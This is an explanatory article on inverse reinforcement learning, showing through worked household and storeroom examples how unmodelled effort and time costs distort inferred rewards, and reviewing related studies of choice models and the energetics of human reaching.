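# Separating a demonstrator's effort costs from the task reward in inverse reinforcement learning

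## How a reward is inferred from behaviour, and where effort enters

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from a record of their behaviour. These methods produce a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in it, according to how much the person values it. Engineers can then train a robot to pursue the same reward. But people also dislike exertion, waiting and hard thinking, so their behaviour reflects how much they want a result minus the cost of the actions needed to get it. A robot that treats this difference as the goal will copy shortcuts that the person took only to save effort or time. Separating the two requires modelling the cost of acting, estimating its size and subtracting it.

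### A household task in formal terms

A person has four dirty cups in an upstairs study, and the dishwasher is in the kitchen below. This person is the demonstrator, whose behaviour the learner observes. A state describes everything relevant at one moment, which here means where each cup is and where the person is standing. Actions are what the person can do in a state, such as picking up a cup, walking downstairs or setting the cups down on the landing. The transitions give the probability of each next state after an action; a cup lowered into the dishwasher rack nearly always ends up there, but occasionally it breaks. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, from the study to wherever the cups finish.

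A reward function, written r(s, a), gives the worth of taking action a in state s. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may name one action for each state or spread probabilities over several. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, use the standard name for the package of states, actions, transitions, reward and discount factor: a Markov decision process. (The discount factor is a number below 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie.)

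Planning starts from the reward and computes the policy. The value of an action, usually written Q(s, a), is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situations it is likely to lead to. The walk downstairs therefore gets credit for the clean cups it leads to, even though nobody enjoys the walk itself. IRL instead starts from the trajectories, usually with the transitions known, and searches for a reward under which the behaviour would have been sensible. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) distinguish plain imitation, which learns how an expert solves a task, from IRL, which learns why the expert behaves that way. If the dishwasher moves to another room, a copied policy is of little use, but a learner with the right reward can plan again.

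Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem for a demonstrator who behaves optimally, and worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set is large. Jordan Alexander points out in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) that every policy is optimal for a reward that is zero everywhere, so the set always includes that reward. To choose among these rewards, Ng and Russell preferred those under which the observed policy does much better than the next-best alternative, and penalised large rewards.

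Researchers who study continuous movement call their version of the inference inverse optimal control. Optimal control takes a cost function and finds the forces at each instant, and the resulting path, that minimise it. *Inverse Optimal Control for Deterministic Continuous time Nonlinear Systems* defines the reverse problem as finding a cost function for which the observed inputs and states are optimal, and treats that function as a weighted sum of known terms. Since a cost is a negative reward, the logic is the same as in IRL with the sign changed.

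The two traditions differ more in which terms they put into the function. In studies of movement, effort is often the main term. *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* (2021) gives the example of a person walking on a treadmill at a set speed for a long time, who may settle on the gait that takes the least effort. Experiments under such conditions have found that people choose many measurable features of their gait to minimise metabolic energy. The task here is little more than a constraint, and effort explains the rest of the behaviour. The same paper warns that the terms in the cost function are hypotheses, which the experimenter has to choose with care. IRL has more often begun with features of the world, such as roads or objects, and left out the demonstrator's physical effort.

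### The softmax choice model

If a demonstrator always chose the best option, such as leaving the cups on the landing every evening, the learner could infer that this option was better than the others, but not by how much. Real people's choices vary, and the variation carries information about the size of the difference.

Let A be taking the cups down to the dishwasher and B leaving them on the landing, and let U(A) and U(B) be the total utility of each to the person, everything counted. On any given evening some small influences also bear on the choice that the observer cannot see, a ringing phone or a sore knee. Write them ε(A) and ε(B). The person picks A whenever U(A) + ε(A) is larger than U(B) + ε(B), which is the same as saying whenever ε(B) − ε(A) is smaller than U(A) − U(B). The standard assumption is that the hidden influences are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided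 bell curve, with mean zero and spread σ. The difference between two such draws follows the logistic curve, and this gives the probability of choosing A:

P(A) = exp(β U(A)) / [exp(β U(A)) + exp(β U(B))], where β = 1/σ.

The expression for P(B) has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other cancels it. Taking the logarithm leaves

log [P(A) / P(B)] = β × [U(A) − U(B)].

In the softmax choice model, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal β times the difference in total utility. When this product is 0, the person picks A 50% of the time; at 1, about 73%; and at 2, about 88%. A person with a large β reliably picks the better option even when the difference in utility is small. (Rawat and Rust write the formula with σ and use β for the discount factor.) Adding the same constant to both utilities changes nothing, so choices reveal only differences in utility. For tasks with many steps,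 Q(s, a) replaces U in the formula.

Economists explain the randomness in choices by assuming that the person always picks the best option but the observer can't see everything that influences the choice. IRL researchers usually derive the formula by giving the agent a bonus for entropy, that is, for keeping its choices varied. Rawat and Rust show that both approaches lead to the same choice probabilities. The economists' explanation is more helpful for thinking about effort because it makes clear what can count as a hidden influence. The ε terms, which represent these influences, average out to zero, so they can include one evening's sore knee. The staircase is there every evening and always counts against the same option, so its cost ends up in U.

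Maximum-entropy IRL extends the softmax model from single choices to whole trajectories. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), the probability of a path through a deterministic environment is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so paths with equal reward are equally likely and those with higher reward are exponentially more likely. Among distributions that reproduce the average features of the demonstrated paths, this one has the greatest entropy, so it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match these averages.

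### Splitting the total

What U contains is up to the person, and for present purposes it has three parts:

total utility = task reward − λ × effort − κ × time

The task reward is the value the person places on the outcome, here where the cups end up, excluding the effort and time needed to get them there. Effort is a measured amount of physical or mental work, such as joules spent or stairs climbed. The effort weight λ converts that amount into units of task reward, so λ × effort is the effort cost. Time is the duration of the task, and κ converts each second or minute of it into the same units, so κ × time is the time cost. Unlike κ, the discount factor shrinks a reward that comes late but subtracts nothing for the time itself. The ratio λ/κ is how much longer the person would let the task take to save one unit of effort. Treating these costs as linear is a simplification, since a fourth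 trip up the stairs may well have a higher effort cost than the first.

In an invented example, the person values cups in the dishwasher at 5 and cups on the landing at 3. Going downstairs takes 4 units of effort and 2 minutes, while stopping at the landing takes 1 unit and 1 minute. With λ = 0.5 and κ = 1, the net value of the dishwasher is 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 and that of the landing is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. With β = 2, the log-odds of going downstairs are −1, so the person does it on roughly 27% of evenings. An effort-blind learner, one whose model of the demonstrator has no effort or time cost, would infer from these choices that the person prefers cups on the landing by 0.5. Adding the extra effort cost of the stairs (1.5) and the extra time cost (1) to −0.5 gives the person's actual preference, which is 2 in favour of the dishwasher.

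The learner in this example is fitting the data correctly. The choice probabilities depend only on U, so whatever function it fits to them will take on the shape of U. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes the expert's reward as a weighted sum of known features. λ and κ would be two more weights to estimate if effort and time were among those features. If they are left out, the weights on whichever listed features correlate with the cost will absorb it. The same problem arises with a state-only reward, which depends on the situations reached and not on the actions that led there, so the cost of the stairs can show up only as a value for being upstairs or down.

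Ziebart and colleagues fitted a total of this kind in their own application, where they had no need to separate its parts. They collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and fitted a cost to 22 features of the routes, including road type, speed, lanes and turns. They assumed that drivers heading for a destination trade off time, safety, stress, fuel, maintenance and other factors, and they call the combined quantity a cost. On trips held back for testing, the routes their model predicted overlapped with the real ones over 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. So the drivers seem to have cared about more than travel time as that model estimated it. We can't tell from the fitted weights how much of the rest was strain on the driver and how much was fuel or safety. A learned penalty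 for a hard left turn, which they express in seconds, could include some of each.

### Effort, skill, belief and error

Effort is one of several reasons why a person may not do what would best bring about the outcome they want. An effort cost explains the failure when the person knows the better action and could take it, but finds it not worth the exertion. For example, they leave the cups on the landing because the stairs are steep, but would take them down if the stairs took no effort. Lack of skill means that the person's actions do not reliably achieve what they are aiming at, as when someone stacks the rack badly and chips a cup. A mistaken belief leads to an action that would have been right if the belief were true, such as leaving the cups upstairs because they think the dishwasher is broken. Random error is a slip with no consistent direction, such as walking past one cup while thinking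 about something else.

Skill, beliefs, error and effort enter the model in different places. Skill affects the transitions, meaning what happens when the person tries something. Beliefs are the transitions (or the current state) as the person imagines them. Error lowers β. Only effort changes the utility. These causes overlap somewhat, since a clumsy person also has to work harder for the same result, but a learner that confuses them will change the wrong part of the model. For example, a learner that attributes the neglected dishwasher to error will choose a lower β, which only moves the choice towards 50/50. This cannot explain why a person who prefers the dishwasher picks the landing on three evenings out of four.

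A learner needs separate assumptions to estimate each cause. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) estimates belief by assuming that agents know the basic structure of a task but not its exact parameters, then inferring what they take those parameters to be. It tests the method on simulated agents catching fireflies in virtual reality. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis players that recovers what servers believe about their chances with each direction of serve. The researchers can do this because the reward is hardly in doubt, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, whereas housework has no such ready-made reward.

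Imitation learning researchers often call any behaviour that falls short "suboptimal", and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn that suboptimal experts can bias a learner. The word is misleading when the demonstrator falls short to avoid effort. The person who leaves the cups on the landing is doing what is best for them once the effort of the stairs is counted, and falls short only when judged by the task reward alone.

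### Two uses that want different answers

Which standard matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes two uses, finding out what reward a natural system is optimising and acquiring a demonstrator's skilled behaviour so that engineers can build it into an agent. A biologist who watches bees forage has the first use in mind and wants the total reward, including effort costs. The effort of flying affects where the bees go, and a model without it would predict the wrong flowers. Economists mostly want the total too. According to Rawat and Rust, economists estimate rewards chiefly to predict what people would do under a policy not yet tried, and such a forecast should include a commuter's dislike of walking to the station.

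Someone who builds a household robot often wants the task reward alone, because the robot does not have the person's physical limitations. But some systems advise people who will still do the task themselves, and that advice should take their effort into account. For example, Rawat and Rust report that Google researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, with hills among the factors travellers weighed, and used those preferences to improve route recommendations by 16 to 24%.

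Effort and task reward do not need to be separated if the robot only has to do as well as the demonstrator, as judged by the demonstrator's own reward. Matching the average features of the demonstrated behaviour is then enough, and Ziebart and colleagues note that this guarantee holds whatever the true weights are, so long as the reward is a weighted sum of those features. The separation matters when the robot should do what the person wants rather than what the person does. Ng and Russell argued for learning rewards because the reward function is, in words that The Gradient quotes, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". That is a fair description of the task reward, but the total also contains λ × effort, which is specific to one person's legs on one staircase. A robot that has learned the total will keep leaving the cups on the landing, even if it climbs stairs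 without strain and so saves no effort by leaving them there.

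## How unmodelled effort becomes a false goal

Suppose a person puts boxes away in a storeroom with two shelves. The boxes belong on the far shelf, and the person values a box there at 8 and a box on the near shelf at 6. Carrying a box to the near shelf takes 1 unit of effort, and carrying it to the far shelf takes 4. To keep the arithmetic simple, let λ and β both equal 1 and ignore the time cost.

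The net utility is 6 − 1 = 5 for the near shelf and 8 − 4 = 4 for the far shelf. Under the softmax choice model, a difference of 1 means the person uses the near shelf for 73% of boxes.

An effort-blind learner works backwards from that 73%. The log-odds are log(0.73/0.27), which is about 1, so with β = 1 the learner infers that a box on the near shelf is worth 1 more than a box on the far shelf. In fact it is worth 2 less. The learner is out by 3, which is exactly the cost of the 3 extra units of effort. For any two options,

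inferred difference in task reward = true difference − λ × difference in effort.

When the better option takes more effort, the learner ranks it lower once the extra effort cost exceeds the true difference in task reward. With more data, the learner's estimate for the far shelf converges to −1 instead of the correct value, +2.

Now a robot takes over the job. It spends 0.2 units of effort on the near shelf and 0.8 on the far one. After subtracting effort, the far shelf is worth 7.2 and the near shelf 5.8, so the robot should use the far shelf. But its learned reward rates the near shelf higher by 1, and the 0.6 units of effort the robot saves there widen the gap to 1.6, so it chooses the near shelf. This counts effort twice, once for the robot and once for the person, whose effort is already included in the learned reward.

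The robot also ends up making less effort than the person. The person took 27% of the boxes to the far shelf, for an average task reward of about 6.5 per box. A robot that always picks the option with the highest learned value takes none there and earns 6 per box. Copying the person's habits would have placed the boxes better, by the person's own standard, than optimising the reward inferred from those habits.

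### Assuming too much effort

A learner with an effort term can also err in the other direction, by overestimating effort. Suppose it assumes an effort gap of 6 between the shelves when the real gap is 3. It adds 6 to the −1 in the choices and rates the far shelf better by 5, when the correct difference is 2. The robot will then use the right shelf, but it will give up too much to get there. If the route to the far shelf carried a risk of breakage that the person would weigh at 3, the robot should use the near shelf, but it would still go to the far one.

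The same assumption does more harm when the person prefers to have the boxes close at hand. Suppose they value a box at 7 on the near shelf and 6 on the far one, with the same efforts as before. The net utilities are 6 and 2, so they use the near shelf 98% of the time. The learner adds the 6 it assumes for the far shelf's extra effort to the observed difference of −4, and infers that the far shelf is better by 2. It wrongly attributes a real preference to avoiding effort, so the robot will put the boxes on the far shelf, where the person does not want them.

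| Effort gap the learner assumes | Inferred for the person who prefers the far shelf by 2 | Inferred for the person who prefers the near shelf by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (effort-blind) | near shelf better by 1 | near shelf better by 4 |
| 3 (correct) | far shelf better by 2 | near shelf better by 1 |
| 6 | far shelf better by 5 | far shelf better by 2 |

Any assumed effort gap between 1 and 4 ranks the shelves correctly for both people, so a rough estimate of effort may be enough to rank two options. Estimating the strength of the preference requires more accuracy, because each unit of error in the assumed effort cost shifts the estimate by one unit.

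A learner can easily overestimate effort, because other causes produce the same behaviour. In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) modelled people who aim at a target they perceive imperfectly. Someone who keeps falling short may be saving effort, or may expect targets to be nearer than they are. In simulations with a single level of perceptual uncertainty, the estimates of effort cost and prior belief were correlated, so a learner could raise one, adjust the other and fit the data nearly as well.

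### Features that absorb the cost

So far the learner has had a separate value for each shelf. When a learner scores situations by their features instead, the weights that absorb the missing effort cost can look like real preferences. Suppose the storeroom has many shelves, boxes arrive at the door, and each metre of carrying takes 1 unit of effort. If the learner's features include distance from the door but not effort, the fitted weight on distance will be too low by 1 per metre. Anyone who inspects the learned reward will see what looks like a preference for keeping boxes near the door.

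Lifting is also tiring, so the learner may infer that the person dislikes high shelves. Similarly, a person who stacks three boxes to save a walk will appear to dislike separate trips, and a robot with that reward will carry unstable stacks even though an extra trip takes it almost no effort. An engineer cannot just delete such weights, because part of each may be a real preference. For example, people also keep heavy things off high shelves because those things could fall.

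Distance from the door matches effort exactly while boxes arrive there and the same person carries them, but it may not once either changes. Suppose deliveries to the two-shelf room now arrive at the back, beside the far shelf, so that the efforts of reaching the two shelves swap. The person would use the far shelf for 99% of boxes, because its net utility is 7, against 2 for the near shelf. The robot's learned reward is still 1 higher for the near shelf, and the extra effort of 0.6 the robot needs to get there is too small to change its decision. The robot therefore carries every box across the room to the worse shelf, wasting effort by copying a habit that saved the person effort.

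A change of body also exposes the error, as the original robot showed. Without such a change, the error stays hidden, because engineers usually check a learned reward by holding back some of the person's choices and seeing whether the model predicts them. The effort-blind learner correctly predicts that the person will choose the near shelf 73% of the time, so it will pass any such test on the same person in the same room.

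Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, give an extreme example of the gap between predicting behaviour and understanding it. Someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts their behaviour on 99% of the days. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but small mistakes elsewhere in it might make it less accurate than the wrong model.

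Experiments with simulated robots have produced this pattern of accurate prediction and bad behaviour. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes reward models trained on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of trajectories. In a task of feeding a patient with a spoon, the model agreed with 97.6% of the comparisons in the test set. A robot trained on the learned reward succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. In a task of scratching an itch, the model agreed with 92.8% of the test comparisons, but the robot succeeded 1% of the time with the learned reward and 97% with the true reward.

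One experiment by Tien and colleagues comes close to the case of missing effort. The comparisons in their feeding task depended partly on whether food stayed on the spoon, but they removed the food from the reward model's inputs. The robot's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The model had put extra weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, which was still among its inputs, and some weight on joint movements that did not affect the true reward. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward with the same restricted inputs still succeeded 99% of the time, so the failure came from the learned reward.

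An effort-blind learner cannot observe the effort that influences a demonstrator's choices, just as this model could not observe the food that influenced the choices it learned from. But a computer generated those choices from a known reward, and the hidden cause was part of the task, so the experiment provides little evidence about how large the error would be with human effort.

Giving the learner features that describe actions does not guarantee that it learns the correct effort cost. In a reaching task, Tien and colleagues used a true reward that penalised the robot's exertion, but the learned reward penalised the torque at one joint and rewarded it at the other for most of the movement. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls such failures reward confusion. It relates them to a video game in which the coin always lies to the right, and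 trained agents can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin.

### Why adjusting β does not repair the error

As with the cups, a learner that treats the person's shortcuts as mistakes and lowers β only makes its predicted choices more even, while effort consistently shifts the person's choices towards the easier option. Without an effort term, the learner infers that the far shelf has an advantage of −1/β, which is negative for every positive β and grows in magnitude as β falls.

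If the learner knows the true task rewards (6 and 8) and has to find β, no positive value fits a person who mostly uses the near shelf. The best permitted value is then β = 0, which describes someone who chooses at random. A learner that used this value in other tasks would ignore everything the person did.

A low but nonzero β only delays the wrong conclusion. Suppose the learner starts with even odds on two hypotheses, that the near shelf is better by 1 or that the far shelf is better by 2. With β = 0.1, the odds favor the near shelf by about 2 to 1 after ten boxes in the observed proportions, and by about 1,400 to 1 after a hundred.

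Fitting β does help with other problems. The best-known test is in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), by Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, presented at AAAI in 2023. Until then, researchers had often left β at 1 or used one value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues argued that a person may be much less reliable at demonstrating a route than at saying which of two routes is better, and that β should reflect this. They fitted β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which a person halts the robot partway along its path.

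Most of their simulations used a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, with a reward for each of four colours. To fit β, they gave the simulated person four known reward functions and collected five pieces of feedback on each. They then used the fitted β to infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback. When the simulated person followed the softmax model, this worked nearly as well as using the true β. Setting β too high harmed the inference more than setting it too low, because it made the learner overconfident about choices that were mistakes.

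They also simulated people with systematic biases, which resemble effort more closely. Fitting β improved on the default for myopia, where the person undervalues later rewards, and for a bias towards the most intense moments of an experience. It did not help when the person was too optimistic about what would happen. In many cases, a learner with the correct model of the bias did much better than one with a fitted β.

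Ghosal and colleagues report the regret for demonstrators with both myopia and the bias towards intense moments. Regret is 0 when the learned reward leads to behaviour as good as the true reward does, and 1 when the behaviour is no better than random movement. Average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the correct model. The standard errors are about 0.1, so the results support fitting β over using the default, but they don't show whether the correct model is better than fitting. They do show that a fitted β can compensate for some consistent biases. Whether it would compensate for effort depends on how effort is related to reward. If the easier option is sometimes better and sometimes worse, effort looks much like noise, and a lower β is a reasonable response. In the storeroom, the better shelf is always harder to reach, and a lower β cannot recover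 the correct ranking of the shelves.

Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. They made the demonstrations hard on purpose. The grid advanced six steps a second, and the marker kept sliding in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. Fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The clearest gain came when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), because a low β for demonstrations led it to request comparisons.

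That result is useful when effort may affect the data, because a fitted β can steer the learner away from the data that effort distorts most. But the study did not measure effort. A straight route on the sliding grid needed fewer key presses than a winding one, so the fitted β may reflect some reluctance to press keys as well as slips, and there is no way to tell how much from the study's design. Ghosal and colleagues say that they left out the mental burden and time that each kind of feedback demands, and they warn against forcing all human behaviour into the softmax model.

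Later work is more flexible but does not remove the difficulty. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) studies a β that depends on the person's situation, and notes that IRL has to account for human suboptimality "in its many forms". In the shelf example, any positive β still ranks the near shelf first.

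In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) studied learners that observe several imperfect demonstrators and assign each one its own β. They proved that such a learner can retain an error of fixed size on datasets where the error bound for their own method is arbitrarily small. They also observed that fitting by likelihood tends to assign high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, even when an optimal demonstrator would not do it.

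Their alternative is to keep every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result by no more than a stated amount. In the two-shelf example, leaving aside how Kim and colleagues scale rewards, the person loses 2 on 73% of boxes, or about 1.5 on average. If the allowed shortfall is 1.5, the learner keeps every possibility from the near shelf being better by 5.6 to the far shelf being better by just over 2. That range includes the truth, so the learner avoids settling on a false ranking, but data from one demonstrator don't show which shelf is better. An allowed shortfall of 0.5 would have excluded the truth, so someone still has to judge how much the person gives up to save effort.

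### Published cases

No one seems to have published an experiment in which they measured a person's effort or time cost, showed that a learned reward had absorbed it, and then observed a robot pursuing it as a goal. The argument that this error occurs therefore rests mainly on the algebra of the choice model and on experiments involving related causes.

The closest of these, *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020), is about people who cannot do what they want, rather than people who would rather avoid the effort. In its example, someone uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee, and the best they can manage is to spill three-quarters of the cup. A learner that assumes the person could have shown any movement will compare this demonstration with many neater ones and conclude that the person wanted to spill. Jonnavittula and Losey note that this happens for any β above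 zero.

Jonnavittula and Losey tested the problem with ten students, who used a two-axis joystick to control a seven-joint robot arm. The three tasks were dropping rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, stacking a marker while the arm moved erratically, and carrying coffee while the cup tilted whenever the arm moved sideways. Standard Bayesian IRL learned to reproduce the flawed demonstrations. Their method compares a demonstration only with similar or simpler alternatives, such as those that need fewer joystick commands. It came closer to the intended reward and produced better behaviour.

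This remedy partly carries over to effort. If a person does something that takes more effort than the alternatives, saving effort cannot be the reason, so the comparison is safe evidence of what they want. Someone who lifts a box onto the near shelf prefers that to leaving it on the floor. But the method leaves out the far shelf because it is harder to reach, so it cannot show that the person would rather have the box there. Jonnavittula and Losey prove a general version of this trade-off for a perfectly rational demonstrator: in the worst case, a learner that overestimates what people can do puts all its probability on the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it learns nothing.

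In human data, too, the way a model treats effort can change what it infers about other quantities. Straub and colleagues fitted seven cost functions, some with an effort term, to people throwing bean bags, sliding a virtual puck and reproducing a force of up to 160 newtons. For one example participant in the force task, the inferred prior belief about the target differed greatly between cost functions, and the best-fitting function included effort. The puck data were not enough to determine which function was right. The study is evidence that effort can distort an inference from real behaviour, but the inference concerned a belief, so it does not show that effort has produced a false goal.

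Work on other limits of the demonstrator has the same gap. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) deals with robots and people who misjudge each other's capabilities, and *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) deals with people who plan using a simplified picture of the task because their mental resources are limited. Both propose that the learner model the limitation explicitly. To show that effort also needs to be modelled explicitly, an experiment would have to establish the task reward independently, measure how much effort the action takes the person, and test the learned reward on a robot that can perform the action with little effort.

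## Physical effort and the cost of time in models of human movement

A learner must quantify effort before it can subtract λ × effort from a person's choices. Researchers in motor control, the study of how the nervous system directs the muscles, have also tried to quantify effort, but to explain how people move. A hand can travel from the worktop to a cup along countless paths and at countless speeds, yet different people reach in much the same way. One explanation is that people pick the movement with the lowest cost, and researchers test it by comparing the predictions of optimal control with real movements.

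### What the models charge for

When people reach for something, the hand speeds up and slows down smoothly, so a graph of its speed is bell-shaped. The time they take is also fairly consistent and increases with distance. *The energetic basis for smooth human arm movements* (Wong, Cluff and colleagues, 2021) discusses the main proposed explanations, most of which account for one of these features better than the other.

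| What the model charges for | What it explains | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | Bell-shaped speed | Charges a heavy arm and a light arm the same for the same movement |
| Scatter of end points | Bell-shaped speed, and slower movement when accuracy matters | Does not explain how long people take when accuracy hardly matters |
| Mechanical work (force times distance) | The energy muscles use in steady work | Predicted speed is not a smooth bell; charges nothing for holding a weight still |
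| Squared force or torque (turning force at a joint) | People's strong dislike of large forces | Predicted peak speed is too low; slower is always better |
| Torque change | Bell-shaped speed | Has little basis in physiology |
| Metabolic energy | A best duration for each distance | Older versions do not explain smoothness; energy alone does not explain why people hurry for a reward |

People also move slowly to reduce the scatter of their end points, which is a cost of inaccuracy rather than effort. Fast movements need larger muscle commands, which carry more noise, so they miss more often. *Reward Pays the Cost of Noise Reduction in Motor and Cognitive Control* treats both energy and noise as reasons to move slowly. Someone who sets a glass down gently may be protecting the glass, in which case a learner that attributes the slowness to saving energy will overestimate λ.

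Computer models of movement usually measure effort as squared force, largely for mathematical convenience according to Summerside and Ahmed (2021), in *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort*. If someone makes the same reach in half the time, speeds double and accelerations quadruple, so the forces that move the arm's mass quadruple too. The squared forces are 16 times larger but last half as long, so their total over the movement is 8 times larger. In general, this total is c/T³, where T is the duration and c depends on the arm and the distance.

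Effort measured as squared force keeps falling as a movement slows, so minimizing it never gives a best duration. *A Representation of Effort in Decision-Making and Motor Control* (Shadmehr, Huang and Ahmed, 2016) describes the odd consequence that a person who accepts a ten-second movement for some reward would also have to accept an hour-long one, because the effort shrinks towards zero while the delayed reward always keeps some value. A model that uses squared force therefore needs a separate cost of time.

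Metabolic energy, the chemical energy the body burns, behaves differently because an active arm burns energy every second. Very slow and very fast reaches therefore both use a lot of energy, and some duration in between uses the least. But before Wong and colleagues' study, nobody had shown from measured energy use why reaches are smooth. They had ten people swing both arms from side to side while a robotic frame held the arms up. As the swings sped up from 0.58 to 1.36 per second, they moved the targets closer together to keep the arms' mechanical power at about 1.2 watts. If muscles used energy only to do mechanical work, metabolic power would also have stayed constant, but it rose from 5.3 to 19 watts above the level for sitting quietly.

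Wong and colleagues attribute the increase to the rate at which muscles build up force, because each burst of activity makes the muscle pump calcium, which takes energy. When a model minimises this energy plus the energy needed for work, its speed curve for an ordinary 30 cm reach correlates at 0.99 with the human one. Minimising torque change gives a correlation of 0.98, so we can't tell from smoothness alone which one people minimise. The experiment measured the energy use of the whole body, not of individual muscles, so some other process could account for part of the increase.

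### The energy of a reach

Shadmehr and colleagues measured how much energy a reach takes. Fifteen young adults sat holding the handle of a robot arm, with the forearm in a cradle, and moved a cursor 10, 20 or 30 cm at five set speeds. They had fasted overnight, and the researchers calculated energy use from the oxygen they breathed in and the carbon dioxide they breathed out. The following formula fits the energy e of one reach, in joules:

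e = a m T + b m dⁱ / T^(j−1)

Here m is the mass being moved in kilograms, d the distance in metres and T the duration in seconds. The fitted constants are a = 15, b = 77, i = 1.1 and j = 2.7. The term a m T is the energy used for as long as the movement lasts, and the other term is the energy used to move fast, which grows steeply as T gets shorter. Shadmehr and colleagues did not vary the mass but assumed that energy rises in proportion to it, as it does when people walk with loaded backpacks.

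For a 10 cm reach with a mass of 2 kg, the formula becomes 30T + 12.2/T^1.7. Setting its slope to zero gives T^2.7 = 20.8/30, so the reach that uses the least energy takes about 0.87 seconds and uses about 42 joules. People usually reach faster than this for things they want.

To explain the hurry, Shadmehr and colleagues put a reward into the same units and let the passage of time shrink the whole:

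utility = (reward − energy) / (1 + γT)

The constant γ sets how fast the value shrinks, and a more impatient person has a larger γ. This is hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls quickly at first and more slowly later. For a reward of 500 joules and γ = 1 per second, the figures are as follows.

| Duration (s) | Energy (J) | Energy ÷ (1 + γT) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 137 | 109 | 291 |
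| 0.36 | 80 | 59 | 309 |
| 0.50 | 55 | 36 | 297 |
| 0.87 | 42 | 22 | 245 |
| 1.50 | 51 | 20 | 180 |
| 3.00 | 92 | 23 | 102 |

Utility peaks near 0.36 seconds, where the reach uses about 80 joules, nearly twice the minimum. The extra energy brings the reward sooner. In their own simulations, Shadmehr and colleagues used j = 3, which moves the duration that uses the least energy to 0.93 seconds and the one with the highest utility to 0.42 seconds. Energy use varies a great deal between set-ups. Wong and colleagues put each of their fastest swings at only about 3.5 joules per arm, so an engineer should not apply figures from one task to another.

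The model predicts how fast people reach in different directions. An arm resists acceleration about three times as much when the hand moves in line with the forearm as when the hand moves across it. In an earlier experiment, people who reached 10 cm with no time limit had peak speeds of around 55 cm a second in some directions and 35 cm a second in others. Shadmehr and colleagues predicted these speeds from measured energy use, adjusting only the size of the reward, and their predictions correlated with the real speeds at 0.83.

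The same arithmetic also predicts which movements people choose. In another experiment, people chose between two equally distant targets, one of which required the hand to finish its path in a heavy direction. In the model, the lighter movement had 16% more utility, and people chose it about 80% of the time. But nobody had measured how much these people valued a reach, so Shadmehr and colleagues fitted the reward, using 310 joules for the speed experiment and 100 joules for the choice experiments. The reward term may therefore have absorbed other differences between the tasks.

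The learner can't infer the reward from duration alone either. A reach of 0.36 seconds is best for a person with a reward of 500 joules and γ = 1, but also for one with a reward of about 346 joules and γ = 2. To learn how much the person values the outcome, the learner needs separate information about the person's impatience.

Some behaviour doesn't fit the model. Shadmehr and colleagues mention people who learned to reach while a robot pushed their hand sideways and kept to a straight path although a curved one needed less force. They also mention people who walked in an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the body, that made their usual step rate take more effort. These people kept that step rate until someone coached them to try others. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that assumed they already knew the gait that took less effort would infer that they valued their old step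 rate for its own sake.

### Why effort subtracts from reward

Earlier models of choice often multiplied the reward by a factor that falls as effort rises. Shadmehr and colleagues reject this because it fails to predict that people and animals move faster towards larger rewards. If utility is reward × f(T), where f includes both effort and delay, doubling the reward doubles the utility of every duration, so the best duration stays the same. Subtracting effort from the reward does predict faster movement. In the example above, raising the reward from 500 to 1,000 joules shortens the best reach from 0.36 to 0.27 seconds and raises its energy from 80 to 122 joules.

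Summerside and Ahmed reached the same conclusion from choices between efforts. For 17 of their 20 participants, a model that subtracts effort fitted better than one in which effort shrinks value hyperbolically. Morel, Ulbrich and Gail (2017), in *What makes a reach movement effortful?*, also argue for subtraction, because a hard job with a small reward can be worse than doing nothing. Subtraction can give such a job a value below zero, which is impossible when a positive reward is divided by a growing number.

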